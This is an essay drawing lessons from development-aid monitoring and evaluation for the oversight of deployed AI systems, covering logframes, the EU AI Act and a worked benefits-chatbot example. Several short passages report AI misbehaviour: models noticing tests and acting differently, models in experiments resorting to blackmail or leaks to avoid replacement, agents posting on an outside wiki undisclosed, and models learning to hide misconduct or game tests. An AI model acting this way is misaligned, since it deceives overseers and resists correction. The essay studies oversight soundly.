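# What monitoring and evaluation in development aid teaches about overseeing AI systems in use

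## Monitoring and evaluation in aid, and the oversight of AI in use

Development aid is the money, goods and expertise that governments, international bodies and charities provide to improve living conditions in poorer countries. The organisation that pays for a project seldom carries it out, and the people it is meant to help are usually a third group, far from the payer. Aid agencies therefore put much effort into finding out what happened to their money, a practice called monitoring and evaluation (M&E). Overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer practice with a similar task. Once a company has released an AI system, people use it in ways its builders never tried, and somebody has to find out how it behaves in those uses.

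### Who pays, who acts and who benefits

In a project to vaccinate children against measles, for example, a ministry in a rich country passes tax money to a United Nations agency, a charity, a contractor or the government of the country concerned. That organisation may then pay a local partner, whose nurses give the injections. The children and their parents pay nothing, and they did not choose the nurses' employer. They know at once if the clinic is always shut, but the ministry may never find out. It learns about the project mainly through reports, which each organisation writes for the one that funds it.

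Those reports have many readers. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, lists project participants, project staff, senior managers, fundraisers, donors, politicians and the general public. These readers need different information. For example, a clinic manager needs to know this week whether the vaccine has arrived, while a minister needs a figure for parliament.

Most donors take their vocabulary from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose Development Assistance Committee sets common norms for aid. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines monitoring as a continuing process of systematic data collection. It indicates to managers and others how far the work has progressed, what results have appeared, including unintended ones, and how the money was spent. Evaluation is a separate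 study. *Evaluating Development Co-operation*, an OECD summary of the committee's norms, defines it as a systematic and objective assessment of the design, implementation and results of a project, programme or policy.

Monitoring and evaluation also differ in who does them. Under principles the committee adopted in 1991, operational staff monitor their own work as it goes along, but evaluation should be independent of the managers who plan and deliver the aid. The OECD's reason is that a conflict of interest could arise if managers alone judged their own activities. However, agencies also run internal evaluations with staff who answer to management, so calling something an evaluation does not guarantee that it is independent.

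### The results chain

Aid workers describe what a project is supposed to do as a chain of five links. The definitions here follow the OECD's *Managing for sustainable development results* and use the measles project as the example.

- **Inputs** are the resources: money, vaccine, refrigerators, nurses' time.
- **Activities** are the work that turns resources into something: training the nurses, driving the vaccine to the villages, holding clinics.
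- **Outputs** are the goods and services that result: 40,000 children vaccinated, say.
- **Outcomes** are the short- and medium-term effects of the outputs: more children are immune, and fewer catch measles.
- **Impacts** are the higher-level and longer-term effects, welcome or unwelcome: fewer children die, and families spend less on treatment.

Each link can fail even when the one before it holds. The nurses may have given every injection but protected nobody because the vaccine had spoiled in the heat. They may have vaccinated mostly children who were already immune. Or measles may have declined for some other reason, and the decline is wrongly credited to the project.

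The OECD notes that an organisation fully controls its inputs, activities and outputs but only partly controls outcomes. The first three are also easier to count. For example, a clinic already keeps a register of injections. Deaths averted are harder to estimate because this requires working out the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the project, which no register records.

Monitoring, like evaluation, can deal with outcomes as well as outputs. Evaluators at the World Bank describe monitoring as regular tracking of every link in the chain of results, including impacts, from the single project up to the whole country. A health ministry that records measles cases every month is monitoring, but it needs an evaluation to find out whether a vaccination campaign caused the cases to fall.

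Monitoring at any link relies on indicators, which are measurable signs of something harder to measure. The number of injections, for example, is an indicator of protection. The OECD warns that an indicator is "always approximate only" and needs interpretation even when measured accurately. An indicator can also lose its meaning once people are under pressure to improve it, which is known as Goodhart's law.

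### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the difficulty common to all of this a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) wants something done and relies on another (the agent) to do it, but the agent's interests differ somewhat from the principal's, and the agent knows more about how the work went. For example, a car owner wants a sound car at a low price, while the mechanic wants to earn a living and is the only one who has looked under the bonnet.

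Neither condition does much harm alone. An agent who wants exactly what the principal wants will volunteer bad news, and an agent whose every action is visible has little room to cut corners. When both are present, the principal can end up rewarding good reports in the mistaken belief that the work itself is good.

This can happen even when no one is dishonest. A charity whose next grant depends on the current one has a reason to describe the current one favorably. A nurse with a long queue may fill in a monthly form from memory. In aid, the problem also recurs at the next level, because the charity is the ministry's agent but also the principal of a local partner that knows things the charity doesn't. Aid also lacks a correction that ordinary trade has. A customer who pays for bread and finds it stale can go to another baker. Taxpayers who fund a clinic don't experience its care, and its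 patients have no payment to withhold if the care is poor.

A principal can respond by inspecting the work, hiring an independent evaluator, paying only for results, or looking for agents who share the same goal. Each of these takes time or money, and the information it produces may itself be flawed.

AI involves two relationships of this kind. In the first, a regulator or the public relies on a company to run its system safely and report honestly on it. A deployer, the organisation that builds an AI model into a product or service, relies in a similar way on the model's developer. In the second, a company or a user gives a task to the AI system itself and then has to judge what the system did. (The AI industry also uses "agent" for a system that acts through tools such as a web browser, while economists use it for anyone who acts on another's behalf.) The first relationship easily fits the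 textbook definition, because companies have commercial interests and know more than outsiders do. It is harder to say whether an AI system has interests in the relevant sense, but the second relationship also involves a gap in information.

### AI after release

Developers test their models before release with sets of questions, simulated tasks and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. These tests are now common and useful, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why they are not enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, published the study in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

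Most tests take place under controlled conditions, which cannot reproduce the variety of what people do with a product. An AI system may also behave differently, sometimes very differently, when given the same input twice, so a passed test is only a sample of its behaviour. A model in use operates alongside servers, filters, software tools and people, and a test of the model alone misses failures in how they interact. Finally, some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently at other times.

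Stein and Dunlop (2024) made a related point in *Safe beyond sale*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. A system's performance may change when someone connects it to a new tool, even one as simple as a calculator, and nobody can foresee the effects of every combination, especially how two AI systems will interact.

Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as the period after a system has entered at least partial operation. They define "monitoring" as any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not, including tracking, data collection, information gathering and evaluation. This definition combines monitoring and evaluation, which aid agencies keep separate. It covers measurements of the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not of society at large, such as economic trends or the spread of AI use.

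Within that scope Rao and colleagues distinguish six categories:

- **Functionality**: does the system still work as intended?
- **Operational**: do the servers and other infrastructure deliver a consistent service?
- **Human factors**: how do people and the system interact, and is the output good and the system transparent to them?
- **Security**: where is the system open to attack or misuse?
- **Compliance**: does it conform to laws, standards and guidelines?
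- **Large-scale impacts**: does it have properties with wide effects downstream, and does it promote human flourishing?

The study's evidence is what practitioners said and wrote. The center's staff started with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly with the help of three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, one for specialists from federal agencies, one for outside specialists and a larger one with NIST's AI Consortium, and revised the categories based on the comments. They expanded the reading to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the statements by theme. This is a good way to learn what people in the field find difficult, but it cannot show how often monitoring fails or how much harm follows. The reading stopped at papers from June 2025, so it doesn't cover experience with the systems now in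 use.

The main finding is that trusted methods are missing. Participants described a lack of standards to monitor against, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." They knew of no vetted list of monitoring tools and were unsure what to do when a monitor found something odd. This is partly because good measures depend on the use, so figures that make sense for one product may mean little for another. Monitors may also lack the answer key that examiners have in a test, because correct answers in live use often come late, are expensive to establish or never arrive, according to the literature in the study. Privacy limits what a monitor may read, and measuring longer-term effects requires long records, which few have kept.

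Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, and security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues cautiously suggest that the interaction between people and AI systems may be underexplored.

Post-deployment oversight includes both monitoring a system after release and having the power to act on the findings. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?", and the study lists this among its open questions.

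### Who can see what

No single party has a full view of an AI system in use. The table shows what each party can usually see, though contracts and laws change this in particular cases.

| Party | Sees well | Sees poorly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data and its test results; traffic on servers that it runs | What a deployer's product does with the model's answers; copies of the model that others have downloaded |
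| Deployer | Its own product, its customers and their complaints | The model's training data and inner workings |
| Regulator | Documents, data and incident reports that the law lets it demand | Everyday use, unless a company supplies figures |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever access and records the company grants | Logs of real use; changes after the study ends |
| User | Their own exchanges with the system | Whether others have met the same fault |

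A developer that supplies its model to other companies may not know how those companies' customers use it unless the companies keep track and pass the information on. Rao and colleagues take this point from earlier research on the transparency of AI companies. Employers have a similar problem with their own staff, who may put work questions to an AI service through a personal account.

What outside evaluators can find depends on the access they are given. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover an objective hidden in a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team that had no samples failed.

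The table leaves out people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it, such as a job applicant whom a system has screened out and who may not know that it exists. Stein and Dunlop count such people as a separate link in the chain. They also sort the information that matters into three kinds: who uses AI, how they use it, and what harm results. In 2024 they judged that governments lacked the power to obtain much of the information about who uses AI, that society had barely debated the information about how they use it, and that reporting of harm was voluntary.

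European regulators have since gained more power, at least on paper. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the European Union's general law on AI, shows what authorities can demand for systems in the law's "high-risk" class. They can demand the documentation and the training and testing data. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. For some systems, chiefly those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, the supervisor is the EU's AI Office, which can inspect premises, order explanations and bring in independent experts. These are powers to request information, and none of them gives a regulator a continuous view of what a system is doing.

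Some of the obstacles protect people. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share, and Stein and Dunlop warn that governments scanning citizens' conversations with AI would limit political freedom.

### Legal duties to monitor, as of December 2026

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, explicitly requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk systems are those for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and those in products that already come under EU safety law, such as toys and medical devices. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance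 throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines the purpose of this monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so on the wording of the law they have applied since the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an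 entry in a database of digital regulation, gives the same interpretation for most of the regulated products. The amendment made the two articles apply earlier to those products, which had until August 2027 under the original Act.

The amendment appears to leave most providers with no enforceable duty to monitor before December 2027. The postponed parts include the requirements against which a provider would check its system and the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission's guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027.

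A separate chapter of the Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind the well-known chatbots, since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the serious risks these pose and keep track of serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can do so. Developers who sign its safety chapter undertake to monitor their models after release, for instance by gathering feedback from users and giving independent evaluators access. Signing is voluntary, and the European Union acknowledges in its amendment that following the code creates no presumption that a company has complied with the law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine, according to the text from Osborne Clarke, is refusing access to a model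 that the Commission wants to examine.

In the United States, the duties come from individual states and are narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Both laws focus on published plans and rare, serious events. Unlike Article 72, neither requires companies to routinely collect data on how their systems perform in ordinary use.

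## When a lesson from aid applies to AI

The case for borrowing from aid is an argument by analogy with three premises:

1. People who oversee AI, like people who fund aid, depend on reports from parties that know more than they do and gain from good news.
2. Aid monitoring failed because of this dependence, and not because it took place in poor countries with weak governments.
3. The remedies that worked in aid did so through mechanisms that people can reproduce elsewhere.

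If all three hold for a lesson, a regulator or developer has good reason to adopt it. There is a serious objection to each, and the second is only partly true.

### Reports from parties that gain from good news

Much of what outsiders know about AI systems comes from the companies that build them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that recent laws in California and New York require large developers to submit confidential summaries of the risks from AI used only within the company, but not the test data behind them. Neither law provides for independent verification. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to an Ada Lovelace Institute report covered in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

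Companies also have reasons to withhold bad news. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a legal article, points out that organisations that design decision-making algorithms see disclosure mainly as a burden on themselves, while the benefits of accountability go to others. Workshop participants in the study by Rao and colleagues likewise saw few incentives to report incidents, and one asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance.

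However, a released AI system is much easier to inspect than a rural clinic. A regulator who doubts a company's account of its chatbot can try the chatbot, and so can journalists, academics and competitors. Outsiders sometimes find things the company has kept quiet. In September 2026 researchers reported that AI agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had been writing on outside websites and had left about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about twenty edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

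This episode supports both the premise and the objection. Outsiders found out even though the company had said nothing in public, but only because the agents had written on a public site, whose edit history let the researchers rebuild the deleted pages. Kwon and Casper note that a system used only inside a company leaves no such traces. An outsider can find a fault in a public product, but can't tell how often it occurs across millions of conversations without the company's records. So the premise is strong for internal use and for measuring how often faults occur, but weaker for faults that any user can reproduce.

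### Poverty or the reporting arrangement

Aid practitioners often explain poor monitoring more simply, as a lack of skills. Experts interviewed for Root's *Does the development sector need to think again about measurement?* (2022) took this view. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group's *Why are monitoring and evaluation systems a core development issue?* similarly calls for stronger institutions, skills and attitudes. If this explanation is right, aid has little to teach about AI companies. A clinic with no electricity and one overworked nurse will produce bad figures whatever her incentives, but a large AI developer has plenty of engineers and computers.

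One way to separate the two explanations is to look at organisations that have both skill and money. If the reporting arrangement is at fault, these organisations should mislead their overseers too. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) gives the example of Volkswagen. Neither the company nor the country was short of expertise, yet Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to defeat emissions tests. It recognised when a car was being tested and changed how the car ran until the test ended. The US Environmental Protection Agency learned of this in 2015.

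An AI case from Latin America supports the same conclusion. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit by their organisation, Eticas, of a national system that scored 3.9 million children to predict which were at risk. The auditors concluded that in practice the system detected poverty, and that it often scored children from groups missing from its training data. They delivered their report in March 2020, but nobody released it. The public learned the result only six years later, and without the country's name. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that auditing capacity appears once somebody requires audits and pays for them. Eticas would benefit from such a requirement, but the unreleased report is good evidence that capacity alone isn't enough.

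Donors' habits also contribute. The OECD's *Locally led monitoring, evaluation and learning* finds that incentives inside development agencies, which are mostly in rich countries, still favour control, standardisation and upward reporting.

These examples show that the arrangement can cause failure without poverty, but not how much of aid's poor record it explains. The shortage of skills is also real, and it affects AI too, particularly the organisations that use it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) followed two AI projects in a large public school system that stalled for institutional reasons, not because the models were poor. One project estimated children's body measurements from photographs. The developers had an early model within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took over six months more because each site had to give approval and access.

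Rich governments have gaps too. The British government lacks ways to measure whether its oversight of AI works, according to another Ada Lovelace Institute report, described in Horton (2026), *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*. The second premise therefore needs to be narrower. Lessons about incentives apply to developers, while lessons about scarce staff and weak institutions apply mainly to deployers and public bodies.

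### Whether remedies survive the move

Remedies that work in one place often fail in another, even within aid. *Bringing implementation science to AI*, by IDinsight, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a solution of sugar and salt that treats dehydration from diarrhoea. The solution works, but for years few people used it. Clinicians preferred intravenous drips, mothers wanted to stop the diarrhoea more than to replace the fluid, and distribution was weak. Use spread after programmes trained mothers and community health workers to prepare the solution themselves.

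A mixture of sugar and salt can fail to spread from one clinic to another, but the example also suggests how a method of oversight might move from clinics to software companies. The mixture acts on the body in the same way everywhere, so it needed no adaptation, but the way of getting people to use it had to change to suit local habits and supplies. Somebody who knows what each part of a remedy does can predict where it will need changing. Legara and colleagues say of their checklist for public institutions, "What transfers is the structured question, not a fixed scoring rule."

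We can tell whether a lesson from aid applies to AI only when we know why the aid measure worked. A trial may show that a package of audits, fines and publicity reduced theft without showing which of the three did so. An AI regulator who copies only the audits is guessing that they were the part that worked.

### The company and the model as agents

An AI company is an agent in one relationship and a principal in another, like the charity in the measles project. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows the company acting as principal. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI found failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. OpenAI is the agent when it reports to the public, and outsiders know about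 this episode because the company chose to publish it.

A company is the same kind of agent as the contractors and charities that work in aid. It has a budget, competitors, a reputation and managers with careers, and it can weigh the cost of a fine against the benefit of a flattering report.

Like a field worker, the model works while its overseer is elsewhere. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further and argues that AI agents fit the economic theory of principals and agents, because they obtain information that is hard for the principal to observe and may act on it without sharing it. The paper cites experiments by the developer Anthropic in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

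This is a good reason to expect models to hide information, but a weaker reason to expect remedies designed for people to work on them. Those remedies rely on things workers already want, such as wages, promotion and the respect of colleagues. A model's tendencies come from its training, and its developer may not know what they are.

Suppose a funder tells clinics it will phone a random sample of the patients on their registers, and the registers become more accurate. The calls expose false entries, and the prospect of exposure deters a manager who could lose the grant or a job. Now suppose a regulator will phone a random sample of customers whose complaints an AI company has marked as resolved. The calls should have both effects here too, because the company can lose money and customers.

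The company might give the same warning to the AI system that handles the complaints. The calls would still expose false entries, but the warning may not deter the system from making them. The model has no grant or job to lose, and being caught doesn't change it unless the developer retrains it or alters its instructions. The warning could still affect its behaviour, since a model's output depends on the text it is given, but we can't predict how from the clinics' result. A model might also behave well only when it recognises a check.

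Retraining the AI system to penalise the false entries that the calls expose carries a different risk, that it will learn to hide its misbehaviour. In the mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), such penalties can favour hidden misbehaviour over open misbehaviour when hiding carries a smaller disadvantage than the penalty it avoids. Nobody has yet tested whether the model's conditions hold in the training of real language models.

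### What makes AI easier or harder to oversee

The biggest advantage of overseeing AI rather than aid is the records. A nurse fills in a register after a consultation, and no aid agency could read a transcript of every one. An AI service can store every exchange automatically, and other AI models can read them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method at OpenAI in which reasoning models examine users' responses to detect that a model has done something wrong and work out what it was.

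Complete records of how an AI system is used are hard to obtain. Participants in the workshops of Rao and colleagues had trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many servers. The logs also belong to the company, so they are much more useful for the company's monitoring of its model than for a regulator's oversight of the company. Logs also record only what happens in the system, not what happens afterwards. IDinsight gives the example of a tool that helps midwives identify high-risk pregnancies. Even if the midwife uses it perfectly, the mother benefits only if she can reach a hospital that has room for her.

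Overseers can also copy a model and run it again on the same input, or change one detail and see what difference it makes. This makes some causal questions easy to answer, whereas nobody can repeat a nurse's morning with a different patient. Overseers need to run each test more than once because outputs vary, and the reruns can't show how a person who took the model's advice would have fared with different advice. Copying also means that a fault in a model is present wherever that version is in use, not just in one clinic, as with a careless nurse.

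AI products are harder to oversee because they change quickly. A measles vaccine is much the same at the end of a three-year evaluation as at the start. *Cutting Through the Noise*, a Center for Global Development post, points out that researchers often can't assess one version of an AI product before the next replaces it. Its suggestions include early measurements that predict later outcomes and continuous evaluation using data from the product.

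Employees who learn what their managers measure may adjust their work to it, but they also forget, get bored or think the measure is silly. Gasser and colleagues argue that AI lacks this protection. When test results feed into training, the model adapts to the test without any person having to understand it or plan a way around it. This pressure arises when a developer trains on the results or chooses between versions by their scores, and a measure can then lose its value faster than it would in a clinic. Testing a finished model doesn't change it, so Gasser and colleagues are too general when they describe the adaptation as happening while the evaluation is still going on.

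A common reason for false reports in aid is that staff cover up mistakes to protect their pay or careers. An AI model has neither, so this reason doesn't apply to it, but an overseer also can't offer it promotion or threaten it with dismissal. Training may give it other reasons to misreport, such as a tendency to seek high scores.

### Programme evaluation in AI so far

Some researchers have already applied methods from programme evaluation to AI, most explicitly through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University. Schwartz and Waters (2026) say in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that FRAME adapts programme evaluation, realist evaluation (finding out what works, for whom and in what circumstances) and implementation science (the study of how to get a method into routine use).

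FRAME plans to have thousands of people carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and describe whether they used the output, reworked it or gave up. Automated scripts will run the same tasks so researchers can see what a test without people misses. FRAME will recreate workplaces and won't collect data from organisations' own systems, so it can't replace monitoring. The 2026 paper describes the plan and has no results.

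The same forum produced CIRCLE, a six-stage procedure that Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) present in *CIRCLE*, a paper for a 2026 conference. The paper illustrates the procedure with a hypothetical school chatbot. Teachers and school leaders first say what worries them, for instance that staff will defer to the chatbot. Evaluators turn these worries into something observable, such as how often a teacher checks a quiz the chatbot wrote. They then run trials, which may include comparison groups, analyse the results and explain them to the school. The last stage is continuous monitoring, whose findings can change the original questions. The procedure combines monitoring and evaluation much as a well-run aid programme would.

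Aid evaluators have also started to work on AI. IDinsight wants to add studies of how staff deliver a programme to an existing four-level framework for evaluating AI in development. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends a full theory of change, an account of how an intervention is meant to produce its effects.

The Center for Global Development's post takes nearly the opposite view of who should learn from whom. It describes social-sector organisations as slow to modernise their monitoring because software is expensive and engineers are hard to hire. It recommends that they adopt the software industry's automated monitoring and its A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. This is sensible advice for a charity that runs a chatbot. However, the post also says that the private sector already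 has standards, which is hard to reconcile with the gaps that Rao and colleagues recorded. Better software also doesn't remove a company's reasons to report selectively.

No study has directly tested whether lessons from aid carry over to AI, for example by applying a remedy from aid to some AI deployments and not to others. Until one does, we can judge each lesson by whether the cause of the result in aid is also present in the AI case. This means finding out who knew the truth in the aid programme, who could check it, what the reporting party stood to lose and how it could respond, then checking whether the same conditions hold for the AI company and, separately, for the model.

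## Logframes and theories of change

Checking whether a programme went to plan requires a plan written in advance and specific enough to be proved wrong. Aid agencies mostly write this plan as a logical framework, or logframe, a table meant to fit on one page. It lists what a project will do, what results should follow, how both will be checked, and what other conditions the project depends on. Many agencies also write a theory of change, which explains why the project's activities should lead to those results. Organisations that run AI systems now have similar plans to write, such as the monitoring plan that the EU's AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems.

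### Where the logframe came from

In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) asked consultants to study how it evaluated its projects. Their manual, *The Logical Framework* (Practical Concepts Incorporated, 1979), describes three faults they found. Plans were too vague for evaluators to compare with the results. Managers justified projects by their final benefits but didn't want to be held responsible for those benefits, because too much lay outside their control. They ended up being held responsible for no results. Without agreed targets, evaluators judged projects by their own ideas of what was good, and their reports started arguments.

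Leon Rosenberg and Lawrence Posner were the main designers of the logical framework, or logframe, a table that USAID tested in 1970 and used in 30 country programmes that year and the next. *The Logical Framework* (MacArthur, 1993) records that USAID required a logframe for every technical assistance project before final approval from 1971, and extended the rule to all its foreign assistance projects in 1974. Canada's aid agency adopted the method worldwide in 1975.

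INTRAC's *The logical framework* (2015), a guide for charities, describes the logframe as a military planning tool that NASA developed further. The consultants said only that their ideas drew on the management of early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine. Either way, the ideas came from engineering projects with a clear chain of command. Gasper (2000), in *Logical Frameworks*, points out that public programmes often lack both a clear chain of command and firm knowledge of what causes what.

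European agencies took up the logframe in the 1980s. Germany's technical aid agency, GTZ, built a longer planning procedure around it, called ZOPP, and made ZOPP compulsory in 1986. The World Bank resisted for years, fearing that a set procedure could become an "intellectual straight-jacket", but had adopted the logframe by the mid-1990s. By 2000, according to Gasper, nearly all aid funders used logframes and most made them obligatory. Fushimi (2018), in *The Puzzle of the Universal Utilization of the Logical Framework Approach*, adds that people outside development aid scarcely use the method or have never heard of it. The logframe spread largely because funders demanded it, so its popularity is weak evidence that it works.

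### How the table works

The original logframe is a table with four rows and four columns. The rows, from the bottom up, are inputs (resources and activities), outputs, purpose and goal. The purpose is roughly what other aid documents call an outcome, and the goal is the wider benefit the project contributes to.

People call the links between the rows the vertical logic. Practical Concepts Incorporated explains it with a commuter who catches the eight o'clock bus and expects to reach the office on time. That prediction is incomplete, because the bus may break down or get stuck in traffic. The full statement is that if she catches the bus, and it doesn't break down, and there are no delays, then she will arrive on time. Each row of a logframe makes a claim of the same form:

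*If we produce these outputs, and these assumptions hold, then we will achieve this purpose.*

The consultants treated each such claim as a hypothesis that the project would test, and they expected more uncertainty at each higher level.

The horizontal logic runs along a row, from an objective to an indicator that would show success, a means of verification (where the data will come from), and the assumptions. The manual's example is a rice project whose purpose is "production increased". One farmer growing 2% more rice would satisfy that. A better version sets a quantity, a quality and a date by specifying that 30,000 farmers with small plots will raise their yields by 50% within two years, with no loss of quality.

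Each level also needs its own evidence. A finished school and trained teachers are outputs, and they don't show that children are learning more. The consultants called confusing these levels one of the most common weaknesses in logframes.

The assumptions column takes the most work to fill in properly. The rice project assumes "adequate" rain, so the planners must find out how much rain the crop needs and in which months, then check the weather records. If eight of the last twenty years were too dry, the assumption is a bad one. The planners can add irrigation, get another project to provide it, lower the target or abandon the project. They should also keep checking the assumptions while the project runs.

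The table also divides responsibility. The manager answers for the outputs, but only has to make a reasonable effort towards the purpose. Superiors who approve the plan accept that its assumptions are outside the manager's control. The consultants were trying to solve the principal-agent problem, and hoped that managers would report bad news early if they would not be blamed for things like the weather. But this arrangement also gives managers a reason to list as assumptions things they could have dealt with themselves.

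### A benefits chatbot

Suppose a city launches a chatbot in January 2027 to tell residents which benefits they can claim. The city buys the underlying model from a developer and supplies the benefit rules itself. The figures in this logframe are invented. The assumptions in each row must hold for that row to lead to the one above.

| Level | Objective | Indicator and target | Means of verification | Assumptions |
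|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer low-income households go short of essentials | Of 90,000 low-income households, the share that skipped meals or missed rent in the past year falls from 30% to 27% by December 2029 | The city's yearly household survey | For the gain to last, benefits keep pace with rents and food prices |
| Purpose | More households entitled to housing benefit receive it | Of 50,000 entitled households, the share receiving it rises from 60% to 66% by December 2028; the city later reverses no more than 2% of new awards | Payment records; an estimate of entitled households from tax data; a yearly audit of 400 new awards | Landlords don't raise rents to absorb the benefit; households don't lose other support |
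| Outputs | (1) The chatbot gives correct and complete answers; (2) residents use it | (1) In a random sample of 500 answers a month, 95% are correct and complete, and at most 1% wrongly discourage a claim; (2) 20,000 conversations a year | (1) Two caseworkers grade each answer separately; (2) chat logs | Residents trust the answers and send in claims; the benefits office decides extra claims within 30 days |
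| Inputs | License a model; load and update the rules; advertise the service | €400,000 a year; three staff; rule changes loaded within two working days | Invoices; time sheets; a log of rule changes | The developer gives 30 days' notice of model changes; the benefits office announces rule changes in advance; the written rules cover what residents ask |

The author has to give up some claims when filling in the verification column. An earlier draft might have set a target of helping 20,000 residents. But the only source is the chat log, which doesn't show whether ten conversations came from ten people or one, so the target has to be a number of conversations.

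Checking the accuracy target costs money. If a caseworker needs six minutes to grade an answer, two caseworkers grading 500 answers each per month will spend 100 hours, which the budget has to include. A sample of 500 still has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a score of 95% can't show whether the true figure is 94% or 96%.

The purpose row has a worse problem, because nobody has a list of the households entitled to the benefit. The city estimates their number from tax data. If a change in method reduced the estimate from 50,000 to 45,500, the share receiving the benefit would rise from 60% to 66% even though no more households received it. Whoever writes the logframe has to acknowledge this and choose the estimation method in advance.

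The city can check some of the assumptions before launch. Raising the share to 66% means 3,000 more awards. If three claims in four succeed, the benefits office will receive about 4,000 more claims, and the plan assumes it can decide them within 30 days. If the office's records show that claims took 55 days last winter, that assumption is already false, and the city can hire caseworkers, launch the chatbot in stages, lower the target or drop the project. The chatbot team should tell the mayor now, because the mayor can hire caseworkers and the team can't.

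The city can also check whether its contract requires the developer to give notice of model changes. If it doesn't, the assumption that the city will be told has no contractual basis.

### Theories of change

A theory of change is an account of the steps by which an activity should lead to a goal and of what must hold for each step to work. Every logframe contains one, but the table has room for only a single route and for the effects that its author wants. A theory of change can also show other people's reactions, alternative routes and ways to do harm. It needs no targets. This is one for the chatbot:

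```
A household is entitled to housing benefit, doesn't claim it,
and hears about the chatbot
   |
   |  needs: a phone; a language the chatbot handles well
   v
1. Someone in the household asks the chatbot
   |
   |  needs: up-to-date rules that cover the question
   v
2. The chatbot answers correctly -----> or wrongly, and the household
   |                                    gives up a valid claim
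   |  needs: trust in the answer; help with the form
   v
3. The household sends in a claim
   |
   |  needs: enough caseworkers; the right documents
   v
4. The benefits office pays ----------> or a backlog grows, and other
   |                                    claimants wait longer
   |  needs: stable rents; no loss of other support
   v
5. The household stops going short of essentials

Side effect: the city closes its telephone advice line, and people
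who can't use the chatbot lose the help they had
```

The logframe has no row for the side effect or the longer waits, though they could cancel out much of the benefit.

AI developers use a different document, the safety case, borrowed from industries such as nuclear power. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. A safety case for the chatbot might argue that it won't reveal one resident's details to another, while a theory of change explains how the chatbot will help residents. The city needs both arguments because neither safety nor usefulness guarantees the other. Both rest on assumptions that can stop being true after release, and monitoring can detect when this happens.

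### Why an accurate model is not enough

Suppose that each of the five steps in the diagram has an 80% chance of succeeding, given that the one before it has succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or about 33%.

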